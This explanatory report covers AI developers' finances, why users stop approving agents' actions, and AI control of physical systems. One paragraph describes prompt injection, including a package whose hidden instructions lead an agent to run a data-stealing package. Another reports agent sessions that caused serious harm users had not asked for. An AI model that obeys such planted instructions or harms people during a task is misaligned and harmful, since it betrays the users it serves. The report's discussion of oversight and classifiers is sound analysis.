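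Long-term contracts are cheaper, but the buyer must guess demand years ahead. By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), the company expected to incur nearly half of this by the end of 2030 and to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. That is about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter.

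Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that suppliers or Anthropic have yet to meet, or on contracts that allow early termination. For example, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis, but that either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. But Tully counted $630 billion in the seven main deals listed in the October prospectus and found that Anthropic could not cancel contracts worth 70% of that sum.

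Customers have made much weaker commitments in return. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, less than it earned that quarter. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that agree to a minimum spend over several years. It told investors in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

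Advance commitments to pay for computing power make it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose a new model would bring in $3 billion a month and need $1.5 billion of computing power a month to serve its customers. If the developer rents that power by the month, it can put off renting it until the release, so a month's delay costs $1.5 billion in lost profit. If it has already promised to pay for the power, the same delay costs the full $3 billion.

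The same reasoning changes Carlsmith's deployment decision. In the earlier invented example, a company that counted the harm to outsiders valued deployment at −5.3, so holding back was better. If holding back meant paying 6 for computing power it didn't use, deploying would again be the better choice.

A developer can still use the capacity that a delay frees to run its older models, train new ones or test the delayed model more thoroughly. In the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for scarce computing power, freeing capacity this way would have saved it money. Commitments create the most pressure when demand is lower than expected, because the developer then has idle machines and less money to pay for them.

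Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added nearly $118 billion before fees. Together these could cover the coming year's commitments almost four times over. A delay of a few weeks would not have threatened the company, although a longer run of poor sales could. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports the company's warning that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others, speed up its debt repayments and endanger its access to computing power.

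Anthropic's shareholders have less direct control over the pace of development than shareholders at most companies. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity alongside shareholders' profits. The founders control an entity with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. The chip and cloud companies that invested $26 billion received shares without votes. These arrangements protect the directors from a shareholder revolt if they delay a model. Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money or keep staff who hold shares.

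Anthropic acknowledged the conflict with safety in its prospectus. It told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one disaster. A company has to disclose serious risks before it sells shares, so such warnings are partly a defence against lawsuits. The insurance warning still matters, because harm that neither the developer nor its insurers can pay for is an externality.

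### Does one company take the whole market?

So far, several companies have earned large sums from AI sales at the same time, and their ranking has changed. Armstrong and colleagues instead assumed a race that ends when the first team succeeds.

Anthropic's revenue was about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, while OpenAI earned $13.1 billion over the full year. By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting the higher revenue. It had already been gaining on its rivals among businesses. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, one of Anthropic's investors estimated from a survey that the company's share of business spending on AI models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in November 2025. The investor benefits from a high estimate, but the 2026 accounts are consistent with it.

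The lead then became less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to model quality. Users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how long Anthropic had to keep customers' data for its Fable model, and a possible seasonal dip. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, and the shortage of computing power may also have held back sales.

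This suggests that an advantage in quality lasts for months rather than years. It also weakens the claim that being late does a developer serious harm. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% even in a summer that was poor by its own standards. Customers who build a model into their software have some reason to stay with it while they wait for a better version. The high retention figure is consistent with this, though it doesn't measure how much the same customers were also buying from rivals.

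Competition on price is harder to escape. Anthropic said that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 5% of second-quarter revenue. The price of a given capability probably fell more steeply, because some customers paid less for a better model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a general-knowledge test fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

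Open-weight models add to this pressure. Any cloud company can download one and sell access to it, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing power needed to run it. Once such a model can do a customer's task well enough, the original developer has to cut its price or offer something better. The makers of open-weight models can also partly catch up by training them on the outputs of stronger ones. If a developer stopped improving its models, its existing product would therefore lose value, even if it kept every customer for a while.

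The market therefore looks more like a series of short contests, each for part of a growing pool of spending, than a race for one prize. Gan's model, in which a year's lead improves a developer's chances without guaranteeing the prize, fits this market better than Armstrong's. But few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. A newcomer would have to match computing commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or find a much cheaper way to train a model. High costs may leave a handful of large sellers, even if none takes the whole market.

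Executives may still behave as if the winner will take everything, because they are thinking about later models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in automating AI research. If one developer did this first and its lead kept growing, sales figures from 2025 and 2026 would be a poor guide to what followed. The race models describe that possible contest more persuasively than they describe today's business.

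### What a funding squeeze would change

The loop depends on investors and lenders as well as customers, and many investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5 and finished about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Investors doubted whether companies could finance their AI projects and whether the spending would pay off, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

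Two weeks after that fall, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the sale price in the largest initial public offering ever (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). This is good evidence that a leading developer could still raise money despite the downturn, but weaker evidence that Anthropic, or anyone else, could raise as much again a year later. The timing is a greater concern for OpenAI, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects to go public only in 2027.

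Borrowing is a separate weakness. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it could spread. For example, if Anthropic's sales disappointed, its suppliers could lose orders and see their Anthropic shares fall just as they had to repay money borrowed to build data centres.

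Developers depend on this debt even when they aren't the borrowers. Press reports collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describe a June 2026 debt deal of roughly $36 billion to pay for chips that Anthropic would lease. If lenders refused such deals, some planned data centres would open late or never, and developers would have less computing power for the next model.

A squeeze would therefore weaken the incentive to build, especially for companies that still need outside money to cover their losses. Some might merge or stop training frontier models. The race theories suggest this would slow development. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, smaller budgets can also make AGI less safe when few firms are racing.

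The surviving developers would also have more reason to cut costs and sell what they already had. They could not easily reduce payments under fixed contracts, so they would try to cut staff, long-term research and testing, and they might move computing power from training to serving paying customers. That would delay the next model, but it could bring existing models to market faster and with fewer checks.

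In a downturn, a business customer short of money might use agents to replace staff, or might cut its AI bill along with everything else. Some organisations had already pulled back because usage charges can rise quickly, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Cheaper models would make replacing staff more attractive. A prolonged downturn could thus slow the training of more capable AI while giving companies more reason to let the AI they already have work unsupervised.

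## Why users let AI act without approving each step

People who use AI in their work can treat its output as advice, approve each action it proposes, or let it act alone. Letting it act alone saves the most time, and as models improve, checking each action seems less worth the time. When users stop checking, other people whom the checks protected lose that protection too.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

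Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the plan itself. He thought a very capable tool could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent.

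The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects AIs that act to win out over AIs that only advise, because they are better at getting things done. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a destination. A person who has to carry out every recommendation also slows the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed. Eventually the person may make the results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, people at first chose most of the moves, and later they picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

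Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard question. Researchers who can stop a trial once the answer is clear often need only a fraction of the subjects that a fixed-size trial would use, and a learning system can save effort in the same way. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

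That last step compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a company with a fixed budget might still get a better tool for its money. Many of the actions on Gwern's list also happen inside the computer. A model can decide what to read and how long to calculate without being able to pay anyone. The argument about intelligence therefore supports building agents more than it supports letting them spend money.

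Carlsmith makes a related case about planning, which he defines as choosing actions using a model of their effects. Planning is useful for work like running experiments or selling products, especially where there is little room for trial and error. Training methods may also favour it, because the most efficient way to automate many jobs may be to train one general system that can plan, then adapt that system to each job. Planning could also emerge as a by-product of training a system hard enough on another task, such as predicting text. Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness. He adds that people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a task, and that he would be substantially comforted if planning systems had no special advantage.

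In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler expects companies to build many specialised AI services, including some that develop new services. Customers could combine these to do almost any job without relying on one system with broad goals of its own. Drexler also thinks people can oversee fast systems without approving every step, by setting the goals and reviewing plans and results.

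Specialised services can act as an agent when combined. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with four services: one writes plans, one predicts how each plan would affect earnings, one predicts whether a panel of people would find each plan legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings, though none does so alone. A person could do the legal and ethical review instead, which Carlsmith considers a useful safeguard, but he expects pressure to remove people from such systems as the automated parts get faster.

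The computer scientist Boaz Barak has challenged the claim that acting is what makes AI intelligent. He pointed out that for a model like GPT-3.5, 99.9% of the computing went into training it to predict text from a fixed collection, and only a light adaptation turned it into a chatbot. The balance has since shifted toward reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Barak never denied that people would build agents, and his point suggests that they will build many. If most of the computing goes into the text predictor, a company that already has one can turn it into an agent with little more.

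Developers now sell the same models as chatbots and as agents, so most customers choose between a tool and an agent mainly by deciding whether to keep checking each step.

### The arithmetic of an approval step

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI does it in 3 minutes, and the person needs another 10 to check the result.

| How the task is done | Total time | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
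| By hand | 60 minutes | |
| AI, then a human check | 13 minutes | 4.6 times |
| Instant AI, then a human check | 10 minutes | 6 times |
| AI without a check | 3 minutes | 20 times |

Checking takes 10 of the 13 minutes, so a faster model hardly helps. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. Halving the AI's time would raise the gain from 4.6 to 5.2, while halving the checking time would raise it to 7.5. A user who wants more speed will therefore look for ways to check less, as DashMart's managers did when they limited human review to exceptions.

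The times in the table hold only if the AI always succeeds. If half its attempts fail, and the person then does the task by hand, the average time with a check is 3 + 10 + 30 = 43 minutes, a gain of only 1.4 times. Users have reason to stop using an unreliable AI or to keep checking its work, and the pressure to drop the check comes once failures are rare.

The error rate at which a user stops checking an AI's work depends on what an error costs and who pays for it. Suppose a check costs $10 of someone's time and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs the user $500. Checking then saves money only if errors occur in more than 2% of tasks (10/500). Below that rate, a user who considers only their own costs will stop checking.

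If each error also costs other people $2,000, the full harm is $2,500, and checking is worthwhile for society whenever the error rate exceeds 10/2,500, or 0.4%. Between 0.4% and 2%, the user gains by skipping the check, but society as a whole loses. At an error rate of 1%, for instance, skipping the check saves the user $10 a task but costs the user an average of $5 in errors and other people an average of $20. The harm to others is an externality, and a rule that made the user pay for it would lower the user's threshold to 0.4%.

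Users also have to guess the error rate. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 tasks will all go well, and someone who sees 50 results without an error may reasonably conclude that the checks were a waste of time.

### What trials of productivity have found

Experiments with programmers have found much smaller gains than the table would suggest, and in one case a loss. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the loss in a trial for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects the developers knew well, and randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their checking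 time on code they threw away.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out zero effect. Both are probably too low, because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions another approach, which is to analyze coding agents' transcripts automatically.

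Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, a study of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers given an assistant that suggests code as they type completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

These trials are weak evidence of the gains available now, because none tested the far more capable agents of late 2026. The mistaken belief in the first trial may be the more lasting finding, since people decide how much to delegate by how much time they think they are saving. Some have less choice because their employer tells them to use AI.

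### How programmers stopped approving

The best data on delegation come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for approval by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may also arise because people who dislike delegating are less likely to reach their 750th session.

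The agent's median run lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that users were delegating less than the models could already handle.

By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with approvals switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who still saw approval prompts approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the prompts. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they paid more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

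In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a special environment without knowing what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People might be more careful with their own projects, where they would have to live with the damage.

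The earlier calculation changes if a $10 check catches only 13.6% of errors. The user then gains from the check only when more than about 15% of tasks contain errors, and society gains only when more than about 3% do. Even someone who cared about everyone affected would often have good reason to drop the check. The case for keeping people involved therefore depends on giving them checks they can do well, such as reviewing a plan.

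Anthropic automated the approval step. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The company's reasoning, as Vorwerck (2026) gives it in *Running auto mode in production*, is that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

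Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it earns more when agents keep running. Its comparison of real sessions is also weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

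Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He worried more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any classifier could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package that steals the user's data. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. The agent could still use its remaining tools without asking.

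### How long a task an agent can finish

Users gain more from leaving an agent alone as the tasks it can finish get longer. An agent that can finish only short tasks returns to its user every few minutes anyway. METR tracks task length with a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on largely software tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

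The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The statistician Fithian (2026) added in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

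A model that fails half the time is also far from the 2% error rate at which the user in the earlier example would stop checking. If an agent with a 27-hour horizon were equally likely to go wrong in every minute's worth of work, it would get 98% of tasks right only if they took a person about 47 minutes or less. Real agents don't fail so evenly, but their 98% horizon is still bound to be much shorter than their 50% horizon.

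The reliable range may be much shorter on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. His ratios imply that models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks up to about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Assuming again that failure is equally likely at every point in a task, the range for 98% success would be about a minute. Some of the tasks employees set may be impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses, and his comparison leaves out Anthropic's models for lack of data. But he is right that tasks a computer can score are neater than most jobs. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

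Programmers can delegate despite such error rates because many of the AI's mistakes do little harm. Automated tests catch some, and a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform for business developers were irreversible, and that nearly half of all actions were in software engineering. Errors can do far more harm in other fields, particularly where AI controls physical machinery.

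### Agents that browse, send email and shop

Consumers can now buy agents that do everyday errands. OpenAI introduced Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and in December opened it to those paying $20. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. They also work without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

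Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Setting up an account takes much less trust than letting an agent spend money, so the figure is a better measure of interest in Muse than of how much people delegate to it. In August, DoorDash had seen no noticeable effect from customers' agents, but neither product had reached many people by then.

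Computing costs held back wider use at first. OpenAI called Dots "compute-heavy" in November and has since begun sending easier tasks to cheaper models. Forlini reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, one of its new models does the more challenging everyday tasks for about a seventh of what its earlier flagship cost. Cheaper agents can watch more accounts and run for longer, which leaves the user's attention scarcer than computing power.

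OpenAI has kept an approval step for spending. Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords, but a feature called Wallet prompts the user to approve each purchase (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). This design makes sense for now because approving a purchase takes a few seconds, a mistaken one could cost hundreds of dollars, and most households don't buy things often enough for the prompts to become a nuisance. If agents start handling groceries, bills and bookings every day, users could come to approve purchases as automatically as programmers approved commands.

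Email is a harder case. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own addresses. A mistaken message usually does the user little harm, so they have little reason to check it. Most of the nuisance falls on the recipient, as the Stockholm café's suppliers found.

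## Why AI is being connected to machines, factories, power systems and vehicles

Companies connect AI to physical equipment mainly because it can adjust the equipment faster, more often or more cheaply than people can. A wrong setting on a valve or a brake can injure someone within seconds, so owners have more reason to keep safeguards than they do for AI that only sends emails.

In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator makes any change needed. For example, if a thermometer reads 18°C and the target, or setpoint, is 20°C, the thermostat turns on the boiler, and the cycle repeats. This is a closed loop because no person stands between the sensor and the actuator. The computers and networks that run physical processes, such as those in power stations and factories, are called operational technology.

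Closed loops are much older than modern AI. For decades, refineries have let computers adjust many valves at once, using rules or equations that engineers wrote and can inspect. A learned controller instead learns from data which settings give the best results. It can handle conditions for which nobody has a good rule, but engineers may struggle to explain its choices or predict what it will do in conditions its data didn't cover.

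### From watching a machine to running it

Owners can give AI more access to a control loop in stages:

| What the AI does | What the owner gains | What still protects the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors sensors and flags problems | Earlier warning of faults | An operator decides what to do and does it |
| Advises an operator | Better decisions from the same staff | An operator judges the advice and carries it out |
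| Proposes exact settings for approval | Less work for each change | An operator can still refuse |
| Sets the equipment itself within fixed limits | Frequent adjustments, day and night | The limits, a manual override and a backup controller |
| Plans across several systems | Savings that no single machine's controller could find | Each machine's own limits, which may not cover dangerous combinations |

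Krans and Idzikowski, two engineers at a company that builds control systems, write in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that most industrial agents are still at the monitoring stage. In their example, an agent notices that a machine's failures depend on how often it has run, not on the time since its last service. The agent suggests a new maintenance schedule, and an operator looks at the evidence and decides. Robots can also collect the readings. Google, for example, worked with the robot maker Boston Dynamics on a model that reads industrial gauges.

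Even an AI that can't change anything affects safety. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, joined agencies from five other countries in publishing guidance on AI in operational technology. They warn that false alarms distract operators, and that operators who rely on an AI may miss dangers that it misses and forget how to run the equipment by hand.

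Approving each change takes a lot of time when settings change often. If an AI proposes new settings every five minutes, it makes 288 proposals a day. An operator who spent two minutes on each would need 9.6 hours a day to review them. The owner can make fewer changes, review them less carefully, or let the AI act within limits without approval.

Planning across systems is attractive because one machine can cause faults in another. Krans and Idzikowski describe a new welder whose electrical noise makes a separate machine fail now and then. An operator could take a long time to find the connection. But an AI that can adjust both machines can also cause problems that neither machine's limits would prevent. For instance, a pump and a chiller might each run within its permitted range but together leave part of a building too hot.

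### Cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling takes about 35% of a data centre's electricity, according to *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025). Conventional controllers often hold the temperature at its setpoint regardless of how much energy this takes. In a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, a 30% cut in cooling energy would save 10.5 megawatts, or about $5.5 million a year at $60 a megawatt-hour. The most efficient data centres already use much less energy for cooling, so they would save less.

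In 2016, Google began using an AI that recommended cooling settings to its data centre operators. The operators learned from it, for example, to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know whether they could get similar energy savings without doing the work by hand (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). By August 2018, the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres.

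Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings that it rated as low-confidence or that broke the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings against a second set of limits. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, which returned the cooling to its ordinary rules.

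When Google's AI began controlling the cooling system directly, the system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30%. Google had removed the approval step but kept other safeguards, including restricting the AI to a narrow range of settings, and accepted smaller savings as a result. It planned to widen that range as the technology matured.

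These figures are old and come from Google itself. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy because other researchers could not check or reproduce it. Live experiments in two commercial buildings provide better evidence. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mankowitz and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane report that a learned controller saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

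According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that controller only chose setpoints for the buildings' existing controllers to follow, and control returned to the ordinary rules whenever it had no safe action available.

Learned control has since saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy in a working data centre, but it has not become standard. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (April 2026) still described its use in production-scale data centres as in its early stages. One obstacle is that a controller trained by reinforcement learning has to try some bad settings as it learns, and in a live data centre these could overheat the servers. Engineers at Meta therefore trained their controller in a simulator (*Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). Buyers may also find it hard to tell what they would gain. *Artificial Intelligence for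 Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to actual energy savings.

A cooling controller can also save energy by letting temperatures leave the ideal range more often. In tests on *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, ordinary controls kept temperatures in that range 77% of the time. One learned controller used 13% less power for cooling but kept temperatures in range only 65% of the time. When the AI could also adjust the valves, it matched the ordinary controls on temperature and still used 10% less power.

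### Running part of a chemical plant

The Japanese company ENEOS Materials had a distillation column that its ordinary controllers could not manage well, so experienced operators adjusted the valves by hand. They had to keep the product's quality steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which reduced the need for steam.

In early 2022 ENEOS Materials let a learned controller from Yokogawa, an industrial automation firm, set the valves on a column at its plant for 35 days. It worked through the plant's existing control system and handled only this task. ENEOS Materials adopted it for regular use in March 2023, after almost another year of operation. Yokogawa reported that the column used about 40% less steam than it had under manual control.

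The trial is weak evidence of the savings to expect elsewhere, because Yokogawa sells the controller and the trial covered a single column that was unusually hard to run. It is better evidence that a chemical company will drop the approval step when the work is tedious, the task is narrow and the controller has run safely for months.

### Driverless vehicles

A person couldn't approve each turn of the wheel quickly enough, so a company that wants to save the cost of a driver has to give software direct control of the steering and brakes. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, keeps staff available to give guidance remotely when a car's software requests it, but the software does the driving. Waymo limits where its cars operate, and in California it also needs state permits.

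The safety results for Waymo's driverless cars are good. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

A distance of 56.7 million miles was too short to show whether the cars also prevent deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected over that distance. Waymo's researchers also had an interest in a favorable result, though companies have to report crashes to the federal government, which makes it harder to leave out bad ones.

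Cars that share software can share its faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because a software error meant they might drive past stopped school buses. The error affected far more vehicles than one human driver's mistake would, but Waymo could also correct them all with one update, which is impossible with human drivers.

A safety measure can cause harm when the software misjudges the situation. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually a sensible response to a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

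### Robots on the factory floor

Ordinary factory robots repeat programmed movements, which works well when every part arrives in the same position. Loose parts in a bin are harder, because the robot has to find each one and work out how to grasp it. A model that can do this could take over work that people still have to do by hand, without engineers programming every movement.

Google DeepMind tested such a system with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One AI model kept track of the overall job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96%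 Success Rate* (2026).

The trial is a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. The number of attempts matters because 24 successes in 25 could plausibly come from a true success rate as low as 80%, while 960 in 1,000 would put the rate close to 96%. The definition of success matters too. If the 96% figure applies to single brackets and failures are independent, the robot would fill a container of five without a mistake about 82% of the time.

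Progress has nevertheless been quick. In July 2026 the previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 32% of attempts at a task with a dustpan, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, Google found that the November model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models, depending on the type of task. It also worked 20% to 30% faster.

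When a robot drops a bracket, the manufacturer mostly loses time, so sorting parts is a sensible place to start. An error near a worker could be much worse. Taking instructions in ordinary language also makes robots vulnerable in a new way, because an attacker can disguise a dangerous request as a normal one. Google released a test of hundreds of such requests. Its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. That result does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, which controlled the robot arms at Mercedes-Benz.

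### Narrow controllers and general-purpose models

The controllers for cooling and distillation read a fixed set of sensors and return a fixed set of settings, so an engineer can limit each setting. Self-driving software handles far more varied situations, but its main outputs are still steering, braking and acceleration. A general-purpose language model can also read documents, write code and use any tool its owner connects. Nobody can list everything it might do with those tools, and it may give different answers to the same question.

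Humanoid robots often combine general-purpose and specialised models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that plans the job and a second model that turns the plan into movements. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model can also coordinate different robots by letting them hand tasks to one another. Separating planning from movement allows hard limits on movement even when the plan comes from a model whose behaviour is difficult to predict.

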